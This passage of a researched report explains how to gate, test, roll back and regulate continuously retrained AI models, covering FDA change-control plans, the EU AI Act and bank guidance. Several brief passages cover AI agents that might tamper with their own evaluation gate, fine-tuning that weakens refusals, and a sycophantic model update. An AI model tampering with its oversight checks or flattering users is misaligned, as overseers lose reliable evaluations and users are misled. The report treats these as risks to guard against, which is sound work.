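The fixed reference also makes the loss easier to measure. According to a formula that Sadeghian and colleagues use, their promotion test needs about 3,400 labelled cases for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between two models, if exactly one of them is right on 10% of cases. Detecting a 0.1-point difference under the same conditions takes about 340,000. Most teams don't have a test set that large, so they couldn't reliably detect a single 0.1-point step of the decline, but they could detect ten steps together.

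Drug researchers use the term bio-creep for the gradual decline that can happen when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the same problem in medical software. The simulated manufacturer kept proposing models that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. The approval rule allowed a loss of up to five points on either measure.

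Both measures fell by about seven points over the simulation when the rule compared each proposal with the last approved model, and by about one point when it compared each proposal with the initial model.

A fixed reference can also be too easy to beat. In another simulation, the proposed models improved from about 70% on both measures and then alternately got worse and better. A rule that compared each proposal only with the initial model approved many of the worse ones, and the final model scored 75%. When each proposal had to be acceptable against every previously approved model, the final model scored 80%, but this stricter rule was slower to approve good models when they were improving quickly.

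*TAME* (November 2026), a paper on self-improving systems, reviews several recent designs and concludes that the standard practice is now to compare each update with the current version. If so, many gates are vulnerable to this slow decline.

### Mistakes that add up

Chance errors accumulate too. If all 144 candidates in a month are slightly harmful and the gate has a 5% chance of wrongly approving each one, the chance that at least one gets through is over 99.9%. To keep the monthly risk at 5%, the team could limit the error rate for each update to 5%/144, or about 0.035%.

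A pipeline with no planned end needs to divide its error budget in a way that allows for any number of updates. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) gives each successive change a smaller share of one overall budget, and the gate rejects a change when the evidence is unclear. In a simple version, update k gets 5% divided by k(k + 1). The shares never add up to more than 5%, but update 144 gets only 0.00024%, so it needs very strong evidence to pass. Eventually the gate may reject nearly everything, including real improvements.

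Such a budget works only if nothing can tamper with it. *SGM* (2025) describes a "statistical Gödel machine" for controlling self-modification, which keeps the evaluator, the access to test data and the record of the budget where the candidate can't change them. The design also requires that a restart not reset the count of tests. If a software agent like the one in the kelp experiment can edit the gate, the gate's error rate can't be relied on.

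### How repeated use weakens a test set

A candidate model can pass a gate by chance because the test set is only a sample. Suppose a gate requires a model to refuse at least 97% of 500 harmful requests. A candidate whose true refusal rate on such requests is 96% has about a 15% chance of passing. If the pipeline retrains with a new random seed after each failure, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of ten such candidates passes is about 80%.

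The problem is worse when earlier results guide later attempts. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who tried 50 changes against the same 100 test cases. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer learned only whether each change had passed, and made further changes in the same direction when one had. A gate with no correction for repeated testing approved at least one worse model in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the gate indicated that the main measure had improved by at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

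An automated pipeline can do the same without anyone meaning to cheat. Engineers look at the requests a candidate got wrong and add similar ones to the training data, so the next candidate does better on the test but not necessarily on other harmful requests.

One remedy is to reveal as little as possible about test results to the developer. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) compares how many test examples are needed when the developer learns nothing from the results and when the developer learns something and might exploit it. Suppose one evaluation needs 1,000 examples to keep its error rate at 5%. By a standard bound, 144 evaluations need about 2,700 examples in the first case. They need about 380,000 in the second, which is the worst case, because each evaluation in effect requires its own test set.

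Reporting only pass or fail and using a stricter threshold reduces the risk of approving worse models, but it also leads to good ones being rejected. In Feng, Pennello and colleagues' simulation, the corrected gates kept the chance of approving any worse model to 10%. When most of 15 proposed changes were real improvements, the simplest correction approved two on average. A method that considered how closely each change followed an update plan written in advance approved 5.5.

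If the gate reports only pass or fail, engineers can't see which requests a candidate answered badly, which makes debugging harder. A team could keep two test sets, one that engineers may study and one that only the gate uses, and regularly replace part of the second. The team would also need to keep the reference model's weights, as well as its old scores, so that it can run both models on the new questions.

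### Shadow tests

In a shadow test, a candidate model runs on live inputs but users don't see its output. Yan, in *A Practical Guide to Maintaining Machine Learning in Production* (2020), recommends using one to check speed, stability and errors, and also suggests comparing the new model's predictions with the old one's. If the old model ranks a product 10,000th and the new one ranks it first, something is probably wrong. For a chatbot, a team could send a reviewer the live requests that the reference model refuses but the candidate answers.

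Sadeghian and colleagues point out that after a sudden change in the right answers, a good new model will disagree with the outdated one almost everywhere. Their emergency check therefore stops a trial only if the new model disagrees with the old one and also gives the same answer to every input while the old model's answers still vary.

A shadow test can't show how people respond to the candidate model, because users see and answer only the old model's replies. A candidate that gradually encourages a vulnerable person's dangerous plan might look normal in any single reply. Agents are even harder to test this way because any payment a shadow copy sent or file it deleted would be real, so the team has to simulate those actions.

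### Canary releases and staged rollouts

A canary release can reveal how users respond over whole conversations, but it exposes those users to the retrained model's risks. It is also a poor way to find rare harm. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of conversations, a team needs about 3/p conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A behaviour that occurs in one in 100,000 conversations would require about 300,000.

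If a harmful behaviour occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a canary release needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one case. A service that has a million conversations a day and sends 1% of them to the canary takes 30 days to collect that many. In five hours it collects about 2,100, with a 2% chance of including a case. The team must also recognise the harm when it occurs. Detecting a rise in the rate from one case in 100,000 to two takes about 1.9 million conversations in the canary and as many in the comparison group, for an 80% chance of detection at a 5% false-alarm rate.

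A targeted test is far more efficient than a canary release if the team knows what to look for. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 includes a certain dangerous request, and the new model complies 10% of the time. Live use would then produce about one harmful answer per 100,000 conversations. If the team makes 1,000 such requests itself, it can expect about 100 harmful answers. Canary releases are more useful for common problems that nobody thought to test.

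A harmful version may even score higher on user metrics, as happened before the GPT-4o launch, because people often rate a harmful answer well if it is the one they wanted. A canary release therefore needs at least one measure that doesn't depend on users' approval, such as a reviewer's count of how often the model falsely claims success.

A staged rollout releases a checkpoint in steps, perhaps to 1% of users, then 10%, 50% and 100%. This limits how many people a common fault affects, and the later stages can reveal overloaded servers or problems that take days to develop. But if each of three stages lasts a day, about 14 newer checkpoints will be ready before the first checkpoint finishes its rollout. Sadeghian and colleagues found a similar conflict in their streams. With the default settings, a full cycle of retraining and trials took about 6,400 records, and their system generally did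 worse where the data changed faster than that. A team that wants careful rollouts has to release less often or roll out only some checkpoints.

### What a rollback has to restore

Yan calls rollback an "insurance policy" and recommends keeping seven or more earlier versions if resources permit. Seven versions cover a week for a model released daily, but only 35 hours for one released every five hours. In the heart-medicine example, the owners would still have needed checkpoint 350 almost a month later.

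Loading the old weights is only part of the work:

| What to restore or remove | Why the old weights aren't enough |
|---|---|
| Conversations and ratings produced under the bad checkpoint | The next training run would learn from them |
| The drift detector's memory | It contains results from the failed model and may raise false alarms |
| The reward definition and data filters | The same fault would produce the same behaviour again |
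| Reward models, smaller models and later checkpoints trained from the bad one | They may have inherited the behaviour |
| Prompts, stored notes and score thresholds | They may suit only the newer model |

As in Cloudflare's outage, the team must stop the automatic process before it restores anything.

The data are the hardest part to roll back. If the bad checkpoint served users for a month, removing everything from that month also removes honest feedback and recent information. Keeping the users' messages and deleting the chatbot's replies only partly solves this, because people wrote many of those messages in response to the replies. Labels from outside the system, such as a bank's repayment records, are safer to keep, although the model may have influenced who received a loan.

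The old model may also have a serious fault. Sadeghian and colleagues warn that automatic rollback in areas such as credit and healthcare can silently restore a model that was retrained because of its known deficiencies. If checkpoint 340 leaked customers' addresses and 345 fixed the leak, software that restores 340 for its high refusal score will bring the leak back. Each checkpoint therefore needs a list of faults found since it was saved, and rollback software should skip any checkpoint that is no longer safe to use. Sometimes no earlier version is suitable, and the team has to turn off a feature until it has a repaired model.

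Rollback can't undo what has happened outside the system. It can't recall a message, make a leaked password secret again or reverse the effects of medical advice that someone followed. Other companies may have trained models on the bad checkpoint's public output, and if the developer published the weights, people may keep their copies. The team has to handle these consequences separately, for instance by warning users and changing leaked passwords.

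### How many updates a person can examine

A human reviewer can consider possible harms that no test covers, but a step called "review" may involve little human judgement. Katalay and colleagues describe a step in which stakeholders "automatically review" a model's performance before release, which sounds more like a software test.

Suppose a reviewer needs two hours to properly check the changes in the data, look into any lower scores and read conversations. Reviewing the 144 checkpoints in a month would take 288 hours, nearly two people's full working time. Someone who spent half of a 160-hour month on reviews could complete 40. Only about a quarter of the checkpoints would arrive during a 40-hour working week, so the rest would have to wait or go to a night shift. At ten minutes each, one person could sign off all 144 in 24 hours of work, but would do little more than look at the scores.

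Reading random conversations is not very effective. If a candidate checkpoint misbehaves in 1% of conversations, a reviewer who reads 50 has about a 40% chance of seeing the problem. It would be better to give the reviewer conversations in which the candidate and the reference model behave differently, plus some random ones in case the selection misses something.

Direct measurements of rubber-stamping, where people approve model updates without properly examining them, are hard to find. The nearest evidence is about alerts. In Shankar, Garcia and colleagues' interviews, engineers who received too many false alarms ignored or silenced them, and Yan gives the same warning from experience. Approval requests might well have the same effect. If one update in 200 is harmful, a reviewer who handles all 144 updates in a month will see fewer than one harmful update a month on average, and someone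 who approves everything will be right 99.5% of the time.

A team can measure how often its reviewers catch faulty checkpoints by occasionally adding a deliberately faulty one to the review queue, in a test system that can't release it, and recording whether the reviewer objects. If reviewers approve six out of ten faulty checkpoints, their approval provides little protection. The team could then reduce the number of reviews or give reviewers better evidence.

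### Approving each update or approving limits

Alternatively, a person can approve limits in advance and let software release any checkpoint that stays within them. For medical software, Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest combining a comprehensive expert review every couple of years with an automatic policy that approves changes in between. They argue that a fully automatic policy can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. Regulators have developed a legal form of advance approval.

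| | Approving every update | Approving limits in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Main strength | A person may notice an unexpected problem | People have time to study the limits and tests |
| Main weakness | Too many reviews for careful attention | Harm that no test measures can pass |
| Effect on speed | Each release waits for someone | Routine releases continue at night |
| Suitable for | Rare or unusual changes | Frequent updates of the same kind |

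For a chatbot updated every five hours, two years between reviews would be far too long. A weekly review would cover about 34 checkpoints, and the reviewer could spend a full day on the latest one before making it the new reference model. But small losses could still add up across reviews, reaching 52 points in a year if the reviewer accepts a one-point drop every week. The gate should therefore also limit the total drop from the first approved model, and weekly reviews should not be able to change that limit.

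Routine checkpoints within these limits could go out without a separate signature. A named person should still approve:

- a new reward, data source or data filter
- any change to the gate or its tests
- a new reference model
- a checkpoint that an agent trained without an instruction to do so
- a checkpoint that falls outside a limit
- the restart of automatic training after a rollback

If nobody is available to approve a new model, the system should keep the last approved one. Yan writes, "Better to have a stale model in production than a misbehaving one." That is sensible for a chatbot's safeguards, where a day's delay usually does little harm. But an old fraud-detection model can be the more harmful choice when criminals change their methods. The owners should decide in advance how long each system may run without an update, and what it should stop doing after that.

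## What regulators require of models that keep changing

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers update their models within limits it has approved in advance. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach, while US bank regulators and the voluntary commitments of large AI companies leave more to the organisation that runs the model.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

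The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Manufacturers generally have to make a new submission before changing a device significantly. A law passed in December 2022 also lets them submit a plan for future changes along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

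The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025, replacing a version from December 2024. The FDA Group, a consultancy, said the update removed references to Biden-era AI policy. The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan has legal force, and the FDA can take action against a manufacturer that departs from its plan.

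A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often updates will happen, and whether software or people will carry them out.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks set in advance.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and in combination with the others.

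Under the FDA's December 2024 text, the protocol for retraining should name the triggers, such as a certain amount of new data or an observed drift. The manufacturer should compare each new version with the original device as well as the last modified one, which guards against small losses that add up. If a version fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record this and not release the change. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will stop anyone from tampering with the training data, and how it will keep its developers from learning too much about a test set they use repeatedly.

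### One update inside a plan and one outside it

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive care software sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The authorised plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a set margin of the original device's.

Suppose the original model's sensitivity is 90% and the margin is two points, so the manufacturer has to show that the new model detects at least 88% of emergencies. The retrained model gives far fewer false alarms and detects 89.5% of emergencies in the test data. If the test includes 1,000 emergencies, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 87.6%, and the model fails. If the test includes 3,000 emergencies and the detection rate is the same, the lower end is 88.4%. The model passes, and the manufacturer can release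 it, update the labelling and record the change without a new submission.

In the second case, the manufacturer finds that a retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. The plan contained no methods for testing such predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission, even though the model is no worse at its original task.

A change can also fall outside a plan because of how the manufacturer made it. In another FDA example, a company retrains a model as planned but has to use a different standard for deciding which answers are correct, so it needs a new submission too.

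Manufacturers have begun to use these plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers also checked that it was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

### How common the plans are, and whether they allow automatic updates

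Few AI-enabled devices have a predetermined change control plan. In *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, Eglovitch (2026) reports that researchers found plans for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Use may be growing, since *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 34 radiology devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of which were cleared in 2025.

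Manufacturers may propose automatic updates, which the FDA will consider case by case. It suggests that manufacturers define boundaries for these updates, and it mentions devices that adapt continuously as they receive new data. Probably few authorised plans allow this, though the number is unclear. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising adaptive medical AI, notes that devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation, meaning that their models don't change by themselves. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning.

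Outsiders can't easily check what starts an update. The review of radiology devices found no predefined drift triggers in the public summaries. Manufacturers can leave confidential details out of these summaries, so the full plans may contain triggers, but a hospital that buys a device may not know when its model will be retrained.

Gradual decline is also hard to see in official data. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture it, because a slow loss of accuracy isn't a reportable event.

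### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. These include software for hiring or for judging whether someone can repay a loan, but not software that detects financial fraud. A general chatbot is usually outside this category unless its provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) intends it for one of the listed uses, so the articles below would not have covered the GPT-4o update.

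None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

**Feedback loops (Article 15).** If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, its provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". A lender's model runs this risk if it trains only on the applicants it accepted. The article also requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate. It sets no numerical limit for either risk.

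**Logs (Article 12).** The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help identify a risk or a substantial modification. Other articles require providers to keep these logs for at least six months and to keep the technical documentation, which describes relevant changes to the system, for ten years. But the Act doesn't list the items needed to reconstruct a single update, such as a hash of the training data or the identifier of the parent checkpoint, so a provider could comply with Article 12 and still be unable to trace a fault to one retraining run.

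Article 14, on human oversight, requires that people be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it safely. It covers oversight of the system in use and doesn't require anyone to approve new weights.

**Substantial modification (Articles 3 and 43).** Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this itself. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

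Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

Suppose the provider of a credit-scoring model documents that it will retrain the model every month on new repayment records, and that the gap in error rates between men and women will stay below two percentage points. A monthly update with a gap of one point is within the documented limits. If the gap reaches three points and the provider releases the model anyway, the update would probably count as a substantial modification, because the provider did not determine that change in performance in advance and the larger gap may affect compliance.

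A provider could instead write that the model "will be retrained as needed", and argue that this covers almost any update. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* observes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description has to be. Whether the provider's argument succeeds therefore depends largely on how strictly regulators read these documents. The Act also doesn't define when a system "continues to learn", so it is uncertain whether Article 15's rule on feedback loops covers a model that the provider retrains in monthly batches.

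### US bank guidance

In April 2026 three US bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is meant mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets and has no specific rule for models that recalibrate themselves. Under the guidance, banks "generally consider" whether to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop a model when its performance departs meaningfully from expectations. How often they validate a model depends partly on how often it changes.

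The 2011 guidance recommended reviewing every model at least once a year, while the new version leaves the timing to each bank. A bank whose fraud model retrains every night could reasonably validate the whole pipeline, test each new model automatically and have experts review the results every month. But another bank could do much less, since the guidance sets no enforceable standards and regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

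The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. It therefore doesn't cover a bank's customer-service chatbot, even if the bank retrains the chatbot on users' ratings. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, announced plans in *Model Risk Management* (2026) to ask for information about banks' use of these systems.

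### Rules and promises for general-purpose AI

Developers of large general-purpose models have separate duties under the AI Act. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security is for developers of the most capable models. A company that signs this chapter writes a report on each model's risks and safeguards before release, makes senior staff responsible for those risks, and has an internal auditor or someone in a similar role check the process.

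The company must update the report if a change, such as further post-training, materially undermines the argument that the risks are acceptable. If it made the change deliberately, it must finish updating the report before releasing the new version. For its most capable models, it also sends the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when a model hasn't changed.

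These rules cover one large update better than many small ones. If each checkpoint differs only slightly from the last, the company may never judge any one change material. The six-monthly report could show the total change, but a system that releases a checkpoint every five hours would have released almost 900 by then.

The Commission's guidelines set a different test for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. Afdideh and colleagues relay Hacker and Holweg's objection that techniques needing very little computing can substantially change a model's behaviour and still fall below this threshold.

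Ordinary fine-tuning can also stay below the threshold. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, 1,600 harmless examples were often enough to weaken refusals. At 500 tokens each, that is 800,000 tokens, while Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models they used, was originally trained on about 15 trillion. If each token takes about the same amount of computing, a company would need over six million times as much fine-tuning data to reach the threshold. The threshold is therefore a poor test of whether a safeguard has changed, though it may be a sensible way to decide who should carry a provider's full duties.

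In the United States, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The commitments are voluntary, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until those standards are published, it isn't clear whether an auditor would examine the rules of a retraining pipeline or only major new models.

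In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company will also voluntarily wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This gives staff time to find problems before the model helps to build its successors. The wait applies only to this internal use of new frontier models, so it doesn't cover small updates to a model already serving customers. It would be hard to extend to those updates in its present form, because a system on a five-hour cycle produces 67 checkpoints in 14 days.

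### The regimes compared

| | Who approves | What is recorded | What triggers renewed assessment | Is rollback required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA plan | The FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer each update | Each change and its test results | A significant change outside the plan or its methods | No, but the FDA asks whether a plan for it exists |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside body | Events in use, and relevant changes to the system | A substantial modification | No, but the provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules |
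| US bank guidance | The bank | An inventory of models and "adequate" documentation | The bank's own policy | No |
| EU code of practice | The developer | Reports on risks, tests and safeguards | A material change, or six months for the most capable models | No, but the developer may have to restrict or withdraw the model |

The White House accord can't be compared on these points until its standards are published.

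The FDA's system and the AI Act can both allow frequent small updates, because the manufacturer or provider can describe them in advance. The FDA's system is the stronger check, since an outside body reviews the limits before the first update. Under the AI Act, most providers will assess their own limits, although regulators can inspect the documents later.

None of the four explicitly requires a team to keep a restorable earlier checkpoint. The FDA comes closest by asking whether the manufacturer will have criteria or a plan for returning devices to a previous version. Engineering advice goes further. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, for example, treats the ability to return to an earlier version as part of any fully automated response to misbehaviour. A duty to withdraw a faulty system doesn't remove the need for an earlier version, because a hospital or bank that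 depends on the system may have nothing else to use.

### Whether fixed plans delay repairs

A common objection to predetermined plans is that they cover only the changes their writers foresaw, while many faults are surprises. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a proposal to add such plans to the EU's law on medical devices, argues that developers of innovative devices often can't anticipate the changes they will need. It also says the cost of reassessment under the current rules often leads manufacturers to sell devices whose models never change, so patients may be left with a model whose performance is getting worse.

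The low number of plans in the United States is weaker evidence for this objection than it looks. Some manufacturers may not want to retrain, and the FDA finalised its guidance only in December 2024, almost two years into the three-year period covered by the count of 794 devices. The researchers concluded that the barriers have not yet been identified.

How soon a manufacturer can release a repair depends on whether its plan covers the change. Suppose a hospital buys a new brand of blood-pressure sensor and the alarm software begins to miss emergencies. If the plan allows for new sensors that meet a stated specification, the manufacturer can retrain, test and release the model at once. If it doesn't, the manufacturer may need a new submission. The FDA aims to decide on the most common type within 90 days, not counting the time the manufacturer takes to answer questions. That is a serious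 delay in intensive care, and restoring an older checkpoint wouldn't help, because the problem came from the change of sensors. The hospital would have to go back to the old sensors or have nurses check patients more often.

Many urgent repairs, however, only undo a bad update. Under the FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, a manufacturer probably doesn't need a new submission if it only returns a device to the specification of its most recently cleared version. A plan can speed this up further by naming the checkpoint to restore and the person who may order it. If OpenAI had been working under such a plan in April 2025, it might have had to launch the sycophantic GPT-4o update later, but it would not have had to delay the rollback.

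The objection is strongest for faults that nobody foresaw and that returning to an earlier version can't fix. The US bank guidance accepts that a bank may urgently need a model before anyone has finished validating it, and recommends that the bank then tell the people affected about the model's limitations, restrict its use or monitor it more closely. A regulator could allow an emergency update to a medical device or a chatbot on similar terms, with a deadline for completing the full tests. Without a deadline, a company could avoid the plan by calling any update an emergency.
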